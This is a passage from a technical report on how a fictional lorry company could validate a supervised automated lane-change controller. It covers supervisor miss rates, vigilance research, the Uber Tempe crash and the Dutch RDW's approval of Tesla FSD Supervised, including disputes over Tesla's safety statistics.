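With 200 near misses, the company can't reliably tell these values of *ξ* apart, yet the highest crash rate they imply is almost 18 times the lowest. In a real fit, *σ* would change along with *ξ* and narrow the range somewhat. Supervised driving also biases the estimate because supervisors cut short many of the worst cases. The company would need to simulate how those cases would have ended.

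Betschinske and colleagues assessed ten ways to reduce the distance, including those described above. They consider extreme value analysis very promising, along with methods that study the events leading up to a failure. But all ten had gaps or other substantial shortcomings, and they found nothing that could fully replace driving on real roads. For example, there is no accepted way to convert scenario tests into kilometres.

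Faster simulation doesn't remove this problem. In *Bayesian Optimization applied for accelerated Virtual Validation of the Autonomous Driving Function*, Awasthi, Imran and colleagues (2025) found a motion planner's failures with 10 to 100 times fewer simulations than an exhaustive search. Their method looks for the conditions in which the software fails. To calculate a failure rate, a company still has to know how often its lorries meet those conditions on the road.

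## Whether the supervisor can catch the controller's mistakes

The result of the invented company's supervised trial will depend on the drivers as well as the software, so the company needs to know beforehand how many errors its drivers would miss.

### Failures multiplied by misses

The company's threshold sheet relies on the relation *D* = *λ* × *m*, in which the harmful failures per km (*D*) equal the failures per km that need an intervention (*λ*) times the share that the supervisor misses or mishandles (*m*). Two invented versions of a controller can have the same *D*:

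| | Failures needing intervention | Share missed | Harmful failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early version | 1 per 5,000 km | 1 in 100 | 1 per 500,000 km |
| Later version | 1 per 50,000 km | 1 in 10 | 1 per 500,000 km |

The later version fails a tenth as often, but other road users are no safer. Whether a better controller reduces harm depends on how quickly vigilance falls as failures become rarer. A simple curve shows the possibilities:

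*m* = *kλ*^(−*β*), so *D* = *kλ*^(1−*β*)

*k* is a constant, and *β* measures how strongly the miss rate rises as failures become rarer. If *β* is 0, supervisors stay equally alert however rarely the controller fails, and halving the failures halves the harm. If *β* is 1, as in the table, improving the controller doesn't change the harm. Above 1, improving it increases the harm. In the earlier example, where errors fell from 100 to 25 per million km and misses rose from 5% to 30%, *β* was about 1.3.

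The curve stops at *m* = 1, where the supervisor misses every failure. Beyond that point *D* equals *λ*, so any further reduction in the controller's failure rate lowers *D* by the same amount. With a supervisor who caught nothing, the invented controller could make only 5 dangerous lane changes per million km, or one every 200,000 km. The shadow review suggests that it would make one about every 42,000 km, or every 600 hours of driving at 70 km/h. The controller therefore still needs supervisors, but they would get almost no practice at catching its dangerous lane changes.

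### Why the advisory data don't give the miss rate

In advisory mode, drivers refused 60% of the dangerous suggestions. That figure is not a reliable estimate of how many errors supervisors would catch, because the advisory display prompts drivers to decide before the lorry acts. Under supervised control, the lorry is already carrying out the manoeuvre, and the driver has to notice the error, judge it and stop it, perhaps after weeks in which every lane change was fine.

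The supervisor also has little time to act. Suppose the controller switches on the indicator three seconds before it starts to steer, and the lorry crosses the lane line two seconds after the steering starts. A supervisor who checks the mirror as soon as the indicator comes on has five seconds to keep the lorry out of the next lane, while one who reacts only to the lorry's movement has two.

The miss rate could still turn out lower than 40%, because a driver who accepts a suggestion without looking may be startled into looking when the lorry moves by itself. The advisory data can't show whether this would happen, because drivers in that stage did all the steering, so they never had to stop a lane change they hadn't chosen.

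A supervisor can fail in three ways, and a test has to count them all:

*m* = 1 − (1 − *q*)(1 − *l*)(1 − *w*)

*q* is the chance that the supervisor doesn't notice the error, *l* is the chance that a supervisor who notices it acts too late, and *w* is the chance that one who acts in time does the wrong thing, such as swerving. If these are 4%, 3% and 3%, *m* is 9.7%, just inside the company's limit of 10%. A study that reports only reaction times gives no estimate of *q* or *w*.

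### How long people take to step in

*Human Factors Evaluation of Level 2 and Level 3 Automated Driving Concepts* (Blanco, Atwood and colleagues, 2015) reports the experiment closest to the lorry driver's task. On closed test tracks, 56 people rode in a Level 2 prototype for three one-hour sessions. An experimenter in the car gave them tasks on a tablet, such as sending an email, and sometimes made the car drift out of its lane while they were busy. A light and a vibrating seat alerted them to some of the drifts but not others.

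| | With an alert | Without an alert |
|---|---|---|
| Drivers whom the experimenter had to tell to take control | 1 of 54 | 23 of 49 |
| Average time to regain control | 2.4 seconds | 4.4 seconds |

The 4.4-second average covers only the people who took over without being told. Including the 23 who might have let the car go on drifting would make it longer. But the experimenter had deliberately distracted these drivers, so 23 in 49 is not a fair estimate of how often someone trying to watch the road would miss an error.

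The difference between the two columns matters more for the lorries. An alert works well when the software can detect that it needs help. A controller that has missed a motorcycle can't detect its mistake, so it changes lanes as it would on an empty road. Most of the dangerous lane changes in the invented case would therefore belong in the column without an alert.

The type of alert also affects how quickly drivers regain control. In an earlier experiment with 25 people, Blanco and colleagues found that drivers took 1.3 seconds on average when a light came on and the seat vibrated, and 4.8 seconds with the light alone. The lorry's indicator is a weak signal by comparison, and a supervisor who has seen it come on for hundreds of safe lane changes has learned that it rarely means trouble.

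An average reaction time can hide drivers who react too slowly. In *Developing and evaluating an human-automation shared control takeover strategy*, Zhou, Chai and colleagues (2021) tested 32 drivers in a simulator, asking them to take over at the moment the car ahead braked hard. Reaction times ranged from 0 to 3.3 seconds, even though the drivers had good reason to be ready: they were aged 22 to 34 and received two requests in each drive of about four minutes.

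The same experiment is relevant to how the lorry's override should work. In some drives, the software kept half of the control after the request. This gave most drivers a larger margin before a collision, but several drivers crashed in the urgent cases. If pressing the brake in the lorry only partly cancels a lane change, the company has to test that design with each kind of error rather than rely on an average benefit.

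Recent work on Level 3 systems, which ask the driver to take over, allows much more time. *Status and Challenges of Level 3 Automated Driving Systems* (Hua, Antona-Makoshi and Neurauter, 2025) reports that earlier studies put a workable takeover time at around 7 seconds and that the United Nations regulation requires at least 10. It adds that sudden obstacles or absorbing tasks may require longer, and that no threshold is universally accepted. The lorry driver gets five seconds at most, without a request. But a Level 2 supervisor is supposed to be watching already, so the comparison depends on whether people actually watch.

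### How well people watch reliable automation

Psychologists call the decline in attention during a long watch the vigilance decrement. In *Driver Vigilance in Automated Vehicles* (2018), drivers spent 40 minutes in a simulated automated car, where their only task was to watch for hazards. As the drive went on, they detected fewer hazards and reacted more slowly. They described the task as demanding and stressful. Space Daily's *Will automated vehicles take the stress out of driving?* (2018) reports that they detected 30% fewer hazards at the end than at the beginning.

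A 30% fall in detection can mean a much larger rise in misses. If a supervisor caught 90% of errors at the start and 30% fewer at the end, the detection rate would drop to 63%. The miss rate would rise from 10% to 37%, and the harm from the same controller would almost quadruple.

A follow-up by researchers at Rice University and Texas Tech University tested 60 drivers, again for 40 minutes. This time the automation could not detect the hazards, such as cars stopped dangerously at junctions or intruding into the driver's lane. Electronics360 reports that accuracy declined by 7% to 21% during the drive. The lead author, Eric Greenlee, said in Rice University's *Warning* (2019) that drivers have to stay alert until the automation is completely reliable, but that they clearly don't.

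People also tire when driving an ordinary car, so part of this decline might come from driving itself. In *Driver Vigilance Decrement is More Severe During Automated Driving than Manual Driving*, Greenlee, Delucia and Newton (2024) found a larger decline with automation than with manual driving. One likely cause is that watching is too undemanding. In *Vigilance Decrement and Passive Fatigue Caused by Monotony in Automated Driving*, researchers at the Technical University of Munich point to monotony and passive fatigue, alongside the older explanation that hard mental work uses up attention.

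Supervisors may also respond differently to the hazards they notice. In the simulator study *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, most drivers responded early to hazards when driving manually but were more reactive when supervising. For example, a lorry driver who is steering eases off when a van ahead starts to drift, but when supervising may wait to see what the controller does and so lose a second or two of the five.

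The experiments have critics. Cabrall (2016) found little overlap between the classic vigilance tasks and published experiments on driving, and major differences between simulator and road studies. The review *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* describes the psychologist Peter Hancock's more radical view that laboratory experiments produce the decline in vigilance by imposing an artificial monitoring task on people. In response, the review cites evidence that performance also declines in realistic settings, including studies of automated driving and military monitoring.

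Measuring vigilance in real cars is harder, because nobody can plant hazards in traffic. In *Vigilance Decrement During On-Road Partially Automated Driving Across Four Systems*, Biondi, McDonnell and colleagues gave drivers a separate detection task to do while using four different systems on the road. They noted that nobody had yet proved the accuracy of this approach for on-road partial automation. *Mind the road* (2025) compared the brain activity of 28 people in partially automated and manual driving in a simulator. Either method could show the company that its drivers were becoming less alert, but neither would measure *m*, because responding slowly to a test signal isn't the same as missing a real hazard, such as a motorcycle.

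There is good evidence that attention falls, but much weaker evidence of how far it would fall in a lorry. The simulator drivers met hazards throughout a 40-minute drive and had no other reason to be there. The lorry driver would wait about 600 hours for each dangerous lane change, which probably makes the miss rate higher than in the experiments. But a real crash would hurt the lorry driver, which may make the rate lower.

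### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car run by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The software was driving, and an operator sat behind the wheel. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed both the software's decisions and the operator's glances:

| Time before impact | The software | The operator |
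|---|---|---|
| About 6 seconds | Drove at 44 mph | Looked down towards her phone |
| 5.6 seconds | Detected the woman but classified her as a vehicle | Still looking down |
| 5.2 to 1.5 seconds | Switched between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other", and mostly lost her movement history at each change | Still looking down |
| 1.2 seconds | Recognised an emergency, and held back from braking for one second | Looked up about 1 second before impact |
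| 0.2 seconds | Sounded an alert and began to plan a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 seconds | Switched off as the operator took the wheel | Began to steer |

Uber had designed the one-second delay because the software raised false alarms, and a needless emergency stop is also dangerous. The software gave no alert during that second. The design relied on the operator to see the danger, take over and brake. The NTSB calculated that an attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to detect the woman and start to respond in time to prevent the crash.

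The operator's phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. She looked down towards the phone for 34% of the 31.5 minutes that the car was moving on public roads. In the last three minutes she looked down 23 times, seven of them for at least three seconds.

Yet about 19 minutes before the crash, the supervisor took control within three seconds when the software alerted her that it was disengaging. She would have looked capable on a takeover test with alerts. Her record also looked good. She had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode, had no reprimands, and had received a performance reward for the last quarter of 2017.

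The NTSB found that her distraction was the probable cause and called such distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, which is inadequate monitoring of a system that rarely fails. It cited research showing that people detect failures less well when failures are rare, the same effect that *β* describes. It also held Uber responsible for failing to recognise this risk and for poor oversight. Uber had cameras facing its operators but rarely reviewed the video. In the few checks it made between April 2017 and February 2018, it identified 18 operators who had broken the phone policy. Most checks followed a report of a possible violation, so they cannot show how common violations were, but they do show that the operator in Tempe was not the only one to break the policy.

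Uber had also removed a separate layer of protection. The Volvo's own emergency braking switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. When Volvo simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement, its system avoided the collision in 17 and slowed the car to below 10 mph in the other three. (The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly.) An independent safeguard adds a third factor to the relation:

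*D* = *λ* × *m* × *b*

Here *b* is the share of the remaining errors that the safeguard fails to stop. For the lorries, the safeguard could be the simple radar check that blocks a lane change when a vehicle is alongside. Unlike *m*, *b* doesn't rise when the driver is bored. But it could be close to 1 for errors the controller makes because its radar fails to detect something, since the safeguard would fail to detect it too.

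### The objection to testing on public roads

Some engineers conclude that nobody should rely on a human monitor on public roads. In *End Public 'Shadow' Driving!*, DeKort (2019) uses "shadow driving" to mean supervised driving, not shadow mode. He argues that it depends on the premises that the software has learned to handle whatever may happen during the manoeuvres and that the human can react fast enough when it hasn't. He calls it a myth that supervised driving is the best or only way to create a fully autonomous vehicle, and recommends simulation and systems engineering instead.

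The vigilance research supports the doubt about the second premise. Fairness is also a concern, because the people a missed error would injure have not agreed to take part. The objection applies to a Level 2 product for as long as it is in use, not only during testing.

The usual reply is that a developer can manage the risk. Uber stopped testing on public roads after the crash and resumed in December 2018 with many changes, which the NTSB describes:

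| Safeguard | Before the crash | After testing resumed |
|---|---|---|
| Crew | Two people until autumn 2017, then one | Two people |
| Gaze monitoring | Recorded video, rarely reviewed | A camera that sounds a chime after several seconds of looking away and sends a report to a manager |
| Time in the driver's seat | Up to 10 hours, with a break after at most 4.5 | Up to 4 hours, with a break after 2 |
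| Training | At least 3 weeks | At least 3 weeks, with more on distraction, fatigue and the software's limits, and a yearly retest |
| Volvo's emergency braking | Off while Uber's software drove | On |
| Top test speed | 45 mph | 25 mph |

The NTSB concluded that adding the second operator and live monitoring "begins to address" the failures of oversight. It asked for safety reports from developers and for an Arizona approval process that examines how developers will deal with inattentive operators, but it didn't recommend ending public testing. Uber made all its changes at the same time and cut its testing to a one-mile loop, so its later record can't show how much each safeguard contributed.

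**Training** can teach people what to look for and how to override the software, and SAE J3018 gives guidance on training test drivers. But the Tempe operator had completed a three-week course that covered jaywalking pedestrians, and the NTSB ruled out a lack of experience or knowledge as a factor. Training may work better if drivers experience a failure themselves. Blanco and colleagues found that people who experienced a lane drift without an alert lost some trust in the system, while trust otherwise stayed high. This would be a reason to expose every new lorry supervisor to some unannounced errors on a track.

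**Shift limits** are a cheap way to deal with fatigue, but they would not have prevented the Tempe crash. The operator had been driving for about 45 minutes that evening, and the NTSB found no evidence that she was tired. In the simulator studies, attention also declined well within an hour.

**A second person** in the cab can spot hazards and makes it harder for the driver to watch television. But in Skitka's flight simulations, a second crew member did not reliably change how often people followed wrong instructions. Two people may each assume that the other is watching. The invented company could afford a second person during a short trial but not on ordinary deliveries, so a trial with two people in the cab would provide little evidence of how well one driver supervises alone.

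**Gaze monitoring** most directly addresses what went wrong in Tempe. A camera set to warn after three seconds would have responded to at least seven glances away from the road in the three minutes before the crash. In an experiment by Blanco and colleagues, drivers prompted after two seconds of inattention watched the road more overall than drivers prompted after seven seconds or not at all. Some drivers ignored the light that came first and responded only when the seat vibrated.

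A camera can track where a driver is looking but not whether the driver is taking anything in. *Distinct oculomotor signatures for task disengagement and reduction in vigilance* treats disengagement and reduced vigilance as separate problems with different signs in eye movements. This suggests that a system that only checks for eyes on the road will miss some lapses in attention. The Centre for Assuring Autonomy's *Safety of shared control in autonomous driving (Safe-SCAD)* describes a more ambitious design, in which a neural network predicts how the driver would respond to a takeover and the system gives visual, audible or vibrating alerts when attention is too low. The design is a proof of concept, and a lorry company would have to check the predictions on its own drivers.

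These replies give good reasons to think that a developer can lower *m*, but none quantifies the reduction. Simulation, DeKort's preferred alternative, can't provide all the evidence either, because its results depend on how well the simulator models other drivers. His objection is most persuasive against developers who use public roads to find out whether their supervisors can cope. The invented company can find out most of that elsewhere before it uses public roads.

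### Testing supervisors before promotion

Suppose the company has investigated automation bias, as its sheet requires, and retrained its drivers. The supervisor test uses the sheet's 10% pass mark, which comes from allowing 5 dangerous lane changes per 50 dangerous choices.

The planted errors should be ones that this controller makes. The reviewers found 45 dangerous choices in the shadow recordings, and the company can rebuild those scenes in a simulator. In seven of the scenes, the controller would have stayed in lane when it needed to move over. Supervisors may find these errors harder to catch because no indicator or movement draws their attention.

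The company should use the simulator to measure whether drivers notice errors in dense traffic. The simulator is less good at showing whether they can correct a real lorry, so the company also needs to test loaded and empty lorries on a closed track. There, an experimenter can trigger an unrequested lane change while the next lane is clear, much as Blanco and colleagues triggered lane drifts. For each error, the company should record when the driver first glanced at the mirror, when they overrode the controller, and whether the lorry stayed under control afterwards.

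Planted errors should be rare, as in the test of faulty suggestions, with at most one in a session and several error-free sessions beforehand. The drivers will still know that someone is observing them, so the company could halve the pass mark to 5%, as it halved the limit for shadow mode. It would then need at least 59 planted errors with none missed, instead of 29.

A test that allows no misses has the same drawback as a zero-event road test. Drivers with a true miss rate of 5% have only a 23% chance of catching 29 errors in a row. If the test plants 180 errors and allows up to 11 misses, the same drivers have about an 80% chance of passing at the 10% limit.

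In the invented test, 60 drivers each come to the simulator on three working days, once in the first hour of their shift, once in the fourth and once in the eighth. They meet one planted error each time, with error-free sessions in between:

| Hour of shift | Planted errors | Missed or mishandled | Miss rate | Upper 95% limit | Median time to override |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 60 | 1 | 1.7% | 7.7% | 2.1 seconds |
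| Fourth | 60 | 3 | 5.0% | 12.4% | 2.4 seconds |
| Eighth | 60 | 7 | 11.7% | 21% | 2.9 seconds |
| **All** | 180 | 11 | 6.1% | 9.9% | 2.4 seconds |

The total narrowly passes, but the sheet requires results from early and late in a shift, and only the first hour passes on its own. The limit for the total is also slightly too low, because each driver counts three times. The median times would not have revealed the problem, because they all fall well within the five seconds available and cover only the drivers who overrode the lane change.

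Three misses in 60 in the fourth hour are compatible with an acceptable miss rate, so the company could test more drivers at that hour before deciding. In the eighth hour, the miss rate itself is above the limit. If the controller makes 50 dangerous choices per million km and the supervisor misses 11.7% of them, 5.8 dangerous lane changes per million km would remain, compared with 5 in advisory mode. Unless better alerts or breaks bring this down, the lorry should go back to advisory mode late in the shift.

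The company should also look at which drivers missed errors. If the same few people account for most of the 11 misses, training everybody more is a poor remedy. A good result applies only to drivers who have used the controller for about as long as those in the test. Someone who has supervised it for six months without seeing an error may do worse, so the company will have to repeat the test.

### Why intervention counts mislead

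Once the controller is driving, the easiest thing to count is how often supervisors step in. A falling count looks like progress, but the count mixes three things:

*I* = *λ*(1 − *m*) + *u*

Here *I* is the number of interventions per km, and *u* is the number of needless ones, where the lane change would have been safe. The controller's errors appear in the first term only if supervisors catch them, so missed errors lower the count.

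In the earlier example, one version made 100 dangerous errors per million km. Supervisors missed 5% of them and intervened in the other 95. The next version made 25, and supervisors missed 30% and intervened in 17.5. Necessary interventions fell by 82%, but the dangerous lane changes that supervisors missed rose from 5 to 7.5 per million km.

Needless interventions can raise the intervention count. The invented controller changes lanes about 2,000 times per million km. If nervous supervisors cancel 2% of the safe lane changes, they add about 40 interventions, more than twice the 17.5 necessary ones. A new group of cautious drivers would make the controller look worse, even though they might be the safest supervisors in the fleet.

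Early interventions are also hard to judge. A driver who brakes before the lorry has begun to move may have prevented a crash, or may have interrupted a controller that was about to wait. The recording can't show which, so the company has to simulate what would have happened if the driver had not braked.

Asking supervisors to classify their own interventions helps a little. After a takeover, Uber's operators could press one of two icons on a tablet, "Critical" for a potentially hazardous situation and "Autonomy" for unusual behaviour that wasn't hazardous. But operators make that judgement under pressure, and they can't report errors they didn't see.

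Telling supervisors to intervene less is worse than leaving the number of interventions alone. In an emergency, Uber expected its operators to step in only when a collision was truly imminent, not because the software had made an error or misclassified an object. Such a rule reduces *u* but leaves less time to act, so it is likely to raise *m*. The invented company should tell its drivers that they may cancel any lane change without giving a reason, and it should never reward a low number of interventions.

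The company can learn about *m* from road driving only if it reviews the lane changes that supervisors allowed as well as those they stopped. There are only 2,000 per million km, so reviewers can rate all of them. Suppose supervisors stopped 60, and reviewers judge that 18 of these would have been dangerous. Reviewers also find 7 dangerous lane changes among the 1,940 that went ahead. The controller therefore made 25 dangerous errors, and the supervisors missed 7 of them, or 28%. If none of the 1,940 had been dangerous, the observed miss rate would have been zero with the same 60 interventions.

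## What authorities accept as evidence

The invented company's threshold sheet rules out supervised driving on public roads until the company has written approval for the lorry, or confirmation that the lorry needs none. The evidence the company needs depends on the country. The RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority, explains that European authorities approve vehicles before they go on the road, while in the US manufacturers certify their own vehicles and the regulator checks them in use.

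The most useful European example is the RDW's approval of Tesla's FSD Supervised on 10 April 2026. Tesla has called the system Tesla Assisted Driving in Europe since October. It is a Level 2 system that starts manoeuvres without asking the driver to confirm them, as the invented company wants its controller to do. Tesla has also published much of its evidence.

### What UN Regulation 171 requires

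UN Regulation 171 covers driver control assistance systems in lorries as well as cars. These systems steer and manage speed while a driver supervises. The regulation distinguishes manoeuvres that the driver starts or confirms from those that the system initiates. If a lorry steers itself into the next lane after the driver presses a button, the lane change is driver-confirmed. The invented company is asking for system-initiated lane changes.

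Before approval, the manufacturer documents how the system works, how it could fail and how it keeps the driver attentive. The authority audits these documents and tests the vehicle on a track and on public roads. After approval, the manufacturer has to monitor the system in use and report on its safety, normally once a year.

The regulation also limits what an approved system may do. Tesla's *Article 39*, an online collection of the company's evidence, lists five exemptions that it requested from the version known as R171.01:

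- On motorways, the system may start manoeuvres without asking for hands on the wheel, provided that it can monitor the driver visually.
- It may do the same on other roads.
- It may start a manoeuvre even if it has just warned the driver about inattention.
- It may corner harder than the regulation allows.
- It may sometimes exceed the speed limit it has detected, to suit the surrounding traffic.

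The invented company would need fewer exemptions because its lorries would change lanes only on motorways and its claim doesn't depend on hands-off driving, hard cornering or speeding. If drivers keep their hands on the wheel, the company might not need any exemptions, but it should ask the authority before designing its trial.

### What an Article 39 exemption has to show

Article 39 of the EU's type-approval regulation (2018/858) lets an authority approve new technology that conflicts with existing rules. The manufacturer has to explain the conflict, describe the effects on safety and the environment, and present test results showing at least the same level of protection as the rules it wants to set aside. Tesla explained the conflict partly by saying that its neural network learns to drive from examples, which doesn't fit regulations written as fixed rules.

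To pass the safety test, an exempted system has to be as safe as one that follows the rules. In Tesla's case, the compliant system would prompt the driver to keep their hands on the wheel and would hold back a manoeuvre while the driver was distracted. A comparison with manual driving isn't enough, because both systems could be safer than manual driving while the exempted one was less safe than the compliant one. For the same reason, the invented company uses advisory mode as the baseline for its claim.

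An approval under Article 39 is provisional until the European Commission authorises it. Until then, it is valid only in the country that granted it and in any others that choose to recognise it.

### What the RDW tested

The RDW examined FSD Supervised for more than 18 months. Its *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised*, which followed a parliamentary discussion with the responsible minister on 16 June 2026, describes over 3,000 hours of testing on tracks and public roads. The tests covered busy cities, many types of road and extreme weather, and included more than 1,000 test runs under European regulations. The RDW also used data from 1.8 million km driven with the system in Europe. Its experts checked whether Tesla's data were complete, accurate and verifiable, and reviewed the company's statistics.

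The hours of testing and the 1.8 million km provide different kinds of evidence. If the RDW's testers had averaged 50 km/h, they would have covered 150,000 km in 3,000 hours. Even with no collisions, that distance would show only that the rate was below about 20 per million km, which is far too loose a limit to compare with ordinary driving. Such tests can still reveal specific faults, such as a camera that fails to detect a driver looking down, and can confirm the manufacturer's measurements. The RDW had to rely on much longer distances driven by Tesla and its customers for evidence about collision rates.

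Since approval, the RDW has required monthly instead of annual reports, and it can investigate further or impose measures on Tesla. Monthly reporting makes sense for a system with little history in Europe, because a fault that appeared just after an annual report could go unreported for nearly a year.

The RDW's description of the result has changed. In April, it wrote that continuous monitoring of the driver made the system "safer than other driver assistance systems", but by June it described the system as "at least as safe as" the others. The June wording is closer to what Article 39 requires, but the RDW has not published the figures supporting either statement.

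### What Tesla's studies measured

Tesla's collection contains eight studies. Owners did nearly all the driving in the North American data, while the European data on driving with the system came from trained drivers in Tesla's engineering fleet.

| Study | Where the system was driving | Main result that Tesla reports |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Distance | North America, Europe | Nearly 2 billion miles with the system in 2025 |
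| 2. Substitute measures of danger | North America, Europe | 74% to 84% fewer automatic emergency braking events in North America |
| 3. Lane changes | North America, Europe | 99% fewer minor collisions per motorway lane change |
| 4. Fatigue | North America | One-third as many signs of fatigue per mile on motorways |
| 5. Collisions | North America | 40% to 69% fewer major collisions, depending on the road |
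| 6. Engineering fleet | Europe | No collisions attributed to the system in 793,000 miles |
| 7. Fixed routes | Europe | Over 99% of about 230,000 tests passed |
| 8. Speed | Europe | At or below the typical speed of nearby traffic in 98% of cases |

The case rests on what happened when the system was driving. None of the eight relies on shadow-mode comparisons or drivers' acceptance of suggestions, although Tesla has collected both kinds of data for years.

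The lane-change study is the most relevant to the invented lorries. It counts minor collisions, meaning impacts that change the car's speed by at least 8 km/h without setting off an airbag. There were 8 in 163 million motorway lane changes with the system and 528 in 106 million by drivers, so the rate was 99% lower with the system. Tesla found only 52% fewer minor collisions across all motorway driving, so the much larger reduction for lane changes needs an explanation.

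How the lane-change study classifies lane changes may explain part of the result. Tesla's collision study counts a crash against the system if the system was active at any time in the five seconds before the crash. The lane-change study states no such rule. If a supervisor took over halfway through a lane change and then hit another car, the study might have counted the lane change as manual.

The comparison also leaves out driver-confirmed lane changes, so the study can't show what happens when a manufacturer removes the confirmation, which is the only question in the invented company's case.

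The study also covers Tesla's request to start manoeuvres after a warning. Of 513 million lane changes with the system, 2.5%, or 13 million, came within seven seconds of a warning about the driver's attention or hands. Tesla takes the low percentage as a sign that drivers were attentive, but it gives no separate collision rate for these lane changes, which are the ones the exemption would affect.

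Tesla also recorded where trained European drivers looked in the five seconds before the car crossed a lane line. When moving right, 91.8% of those using the system made at least one relevant check, compared with 81.4% of those driving manually. This is reasonable evidence that supervising did not make trained drivers stop checking, though a glance at the car's central screen counted as a check. Tesla says separate demonstration drives with people who were not trained safety drivers gave consistent results.

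In the fixed-route study, trained drivers repeated difficult routes in six cities, and a test counted as failed if they had to take over. Tesla reports 2,267 failures in 611 runs covering about 22,900 km, or roughly one failure every 10 km, although a single takeover could have failed several tests at once. It also reports no safety-critical events on these routes. The system therefore needed frequent help on hard city roads, and trained drivers gave it in time. The study doesn't show how often an ordinary owner would have missed the same errors.

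### Whether the comparison groups match

In June 2026, Reuters reported that Tesla had given European regulators misleading safety statistics. *Exclusive-Tesla presented misleading ‘Full Self-Driving’ safety data to European regulators* (The Star, 2026) describes a November 2024 letter in which Tesla sent the RDW a link to its public safety report. Tesla's leaders had been claiming that Full Self-Driving was up to ten times safer than human drivers. *Tesla Fed Misleading FSD Safety Numbers to European Regulators, Reuters Finds* (EVXL, 2026) reports that ten of the eleven traffic-safety researchers who reviewed Tesla's method for Reuters called the figures misleading marketing.

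The researchers had good grounds, because Tesla had compared airbag crashes in its own cars with a US crash rate that included much less severe accidents. It had also compared its cars with the average US vehicle, which is 12.8 years old, while the average Tesla on US roads is 4.1 years old, according to newmobility.news' *Reuters* (2026). Koopman likened the comparison to boasting that a jet is faster than a Second World War bomber. Newer cars have better crash-avoidance technology whether or not they can drive themselves.

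The studies in Tesla's Article 39 collection are better than this. They compare the system with Teslas that have modern safety features, and they separate motorways from other roads. The RDW also says that its own assessment compared test vehicles in Europe with recent Teslas that met European safety rules but did not have the system. Criticism of the public claim therefore doesn't automatically apply to the approval. But each of the better comparisons still leaves something out:

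| Comparison | With the system | Without the system | What else differs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla's public claim | Teslas, airbag crashes | All US vehicles, a wider range of crashes | The age of the car and the severity of the crash |
| Tesla's collision study | North American owners | North American owners driving manually | When and where owners choose to use the system |
| The same study, by region | North American owners | European owners driving manually | Roads, traffic and driving habits |
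| Tesla's braking study in Europe | Trained drivers | European owners driving manually | The drivers' training and the purpose of the trip |
| The RDW's assessment | Test vehicles in Europe | Recent Teslas without the system | Probably the drivers, but the RDW has published no results |

Tesla acknowledges that its fleet studies don't control for weather, traffic density, time of day or the difficulty of the situation. Suppose, as an invented example, that a system has no effect on safety, and that crashes happen at a rate of 0.1 per million miles in easy conditions and 0.4 in hard ones. If 90% of miles driven with the system are in easy conditions, but only 60% of manual miles are, the crash rates will be 0.13 with the system and 0.22 without it, and the system will seem to prevent 41% of crashes. Tesla reports a 45% reduction in major collisions on motorways, meaning those in which an airbag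 or similar restraint deployed. The reduction caused by the system could be anywhere from most of that to very little.

Tesla's comparison across continents is less favourable. On motorways, North American owners using the system had 0.118 major collisions per million miles, while European owners driving manually had 0.117. On small local roads, the difference was also too small to distinguish from chance. European motorways appear to be safer than American ones, so the system might do better there. But manual drivers' collision rate is lower on European motorways than on American ones by about as much as the system appears to reduce it in America. Because roads and driving habits alone can make that much difference, American results are a poor basis for predicting a European collision rate.

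The RDW says the American and European versions of the software are not comparable. If so, the American studies are at best indirect evidence about the version it approved.

Assessors also need to check Tesla's summaries against its tables, because the summaries contain small errors. The company says six of its eight comparisons between American use of the system and European manual driving were statistically significant, but the table shows five. It also says emergency braking in Europe was 77% to 97% less frequent with the system on all but local roads, but its statistical results show a 70% reduction on urban collector roads. On local roads, they show slightly more emergency braking with the system.

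The invented lorry company could make a cleaner comparison than Tesla. Once it had permission for a trial, it could randomly assign each lorry to advisory mode or supervised control at the start of every week. Drivers, roads and weather would then balance out between the two groups, and supervised control would be compared with the right baseline, advisory mode.

### What zero collisions can show

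Tesla's engineering fleet had no collisions attributed to the system in 793,000 miles in Europe. The zero-event upper bound is 3 / 0.793, or about 3.8 collisions per million miles. Tesla gives the distance as 993,940 miles elsewhere in the same study, which would lower the bound to about 3.0.

| Driving in Tesla's European engineering fleet | Miles | Collisions | Upper 95% limit per million miles |
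|---|---|---|---|
| With the system, according to the summary | 793,000 | 0 | 3.8 |
| With the system, according to the detailed figures | 993,940 | 0 | 3.0 |
| Trained drivers, without the system | 1,953,566 | 0 | 1.5 |

European owners driving modern Teslas manually would have had about one major or minor collision per million miles on the same mix of roads. At that rate, they would have had a 44% chance of driving 793,000 miles without a collision, and a 35% chance over the longer distance. To show with 95% confidence that the system was no worse than these owners, the fleet would have needed to drive about 2.9 million miles without a collision.

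The more serious difficulty is in the last row of the table, which shows that trained drivers also had no collisions when they drove manually, over nearly twice the distance. The clean record with the system could therefore be due to the system, the people supervising it, or both, and ordinary owners might not match it.

Owners in the Netherlands have since driven much further. In June, the RDW reported that nearly 40,000 Teslas had covered about 24 million km with the system "without any relevant incidents". (Some reports give this distance in miles, which would make it 60% longer.) If there were no events, the upper limit on their rate would be one per 8 million km. But the RDW doesn't define "relevant", so it's unclear which events this limit covers.

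Vasquez (2026), in *The Netherlands Data Is Compelling — and Full of Holes*, describes a Tesla report on almost the same period. The report covers 23.6 million km, including 16.6 million km on motorways, where there were no collisions. At the rates for European owners driving manually, the full distance would have produced about three major collisions and ten minor ones. Vasquez also reports 3.5 times fewer collisions than in manual driving, which suggests that there were a few collisions. If so, the RDW must have excluded some as not relevant, and anyone relying on the 24 million km needs to know which ones.

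The distance also averages only about 600 km per car. Most of these drivers were new to the system and had little time to become complacent. The monthly reports will be more informative after a year or two, when many owners will have gone months without needing to step in.

### The dispute over openness and speed

The RDW denied that Tesla had misled it. It said it had done extensive testing itself and checked how Tesla collected its data, rather than relying only on the manufacturer's information. The Swedish Transport Agency declined to discuss Tesla's figures but told Reuters that its regulators "look beyond headline figures". These answers are plausible, since a link in a letter doesn't show that a regulator believed the claims behind it.

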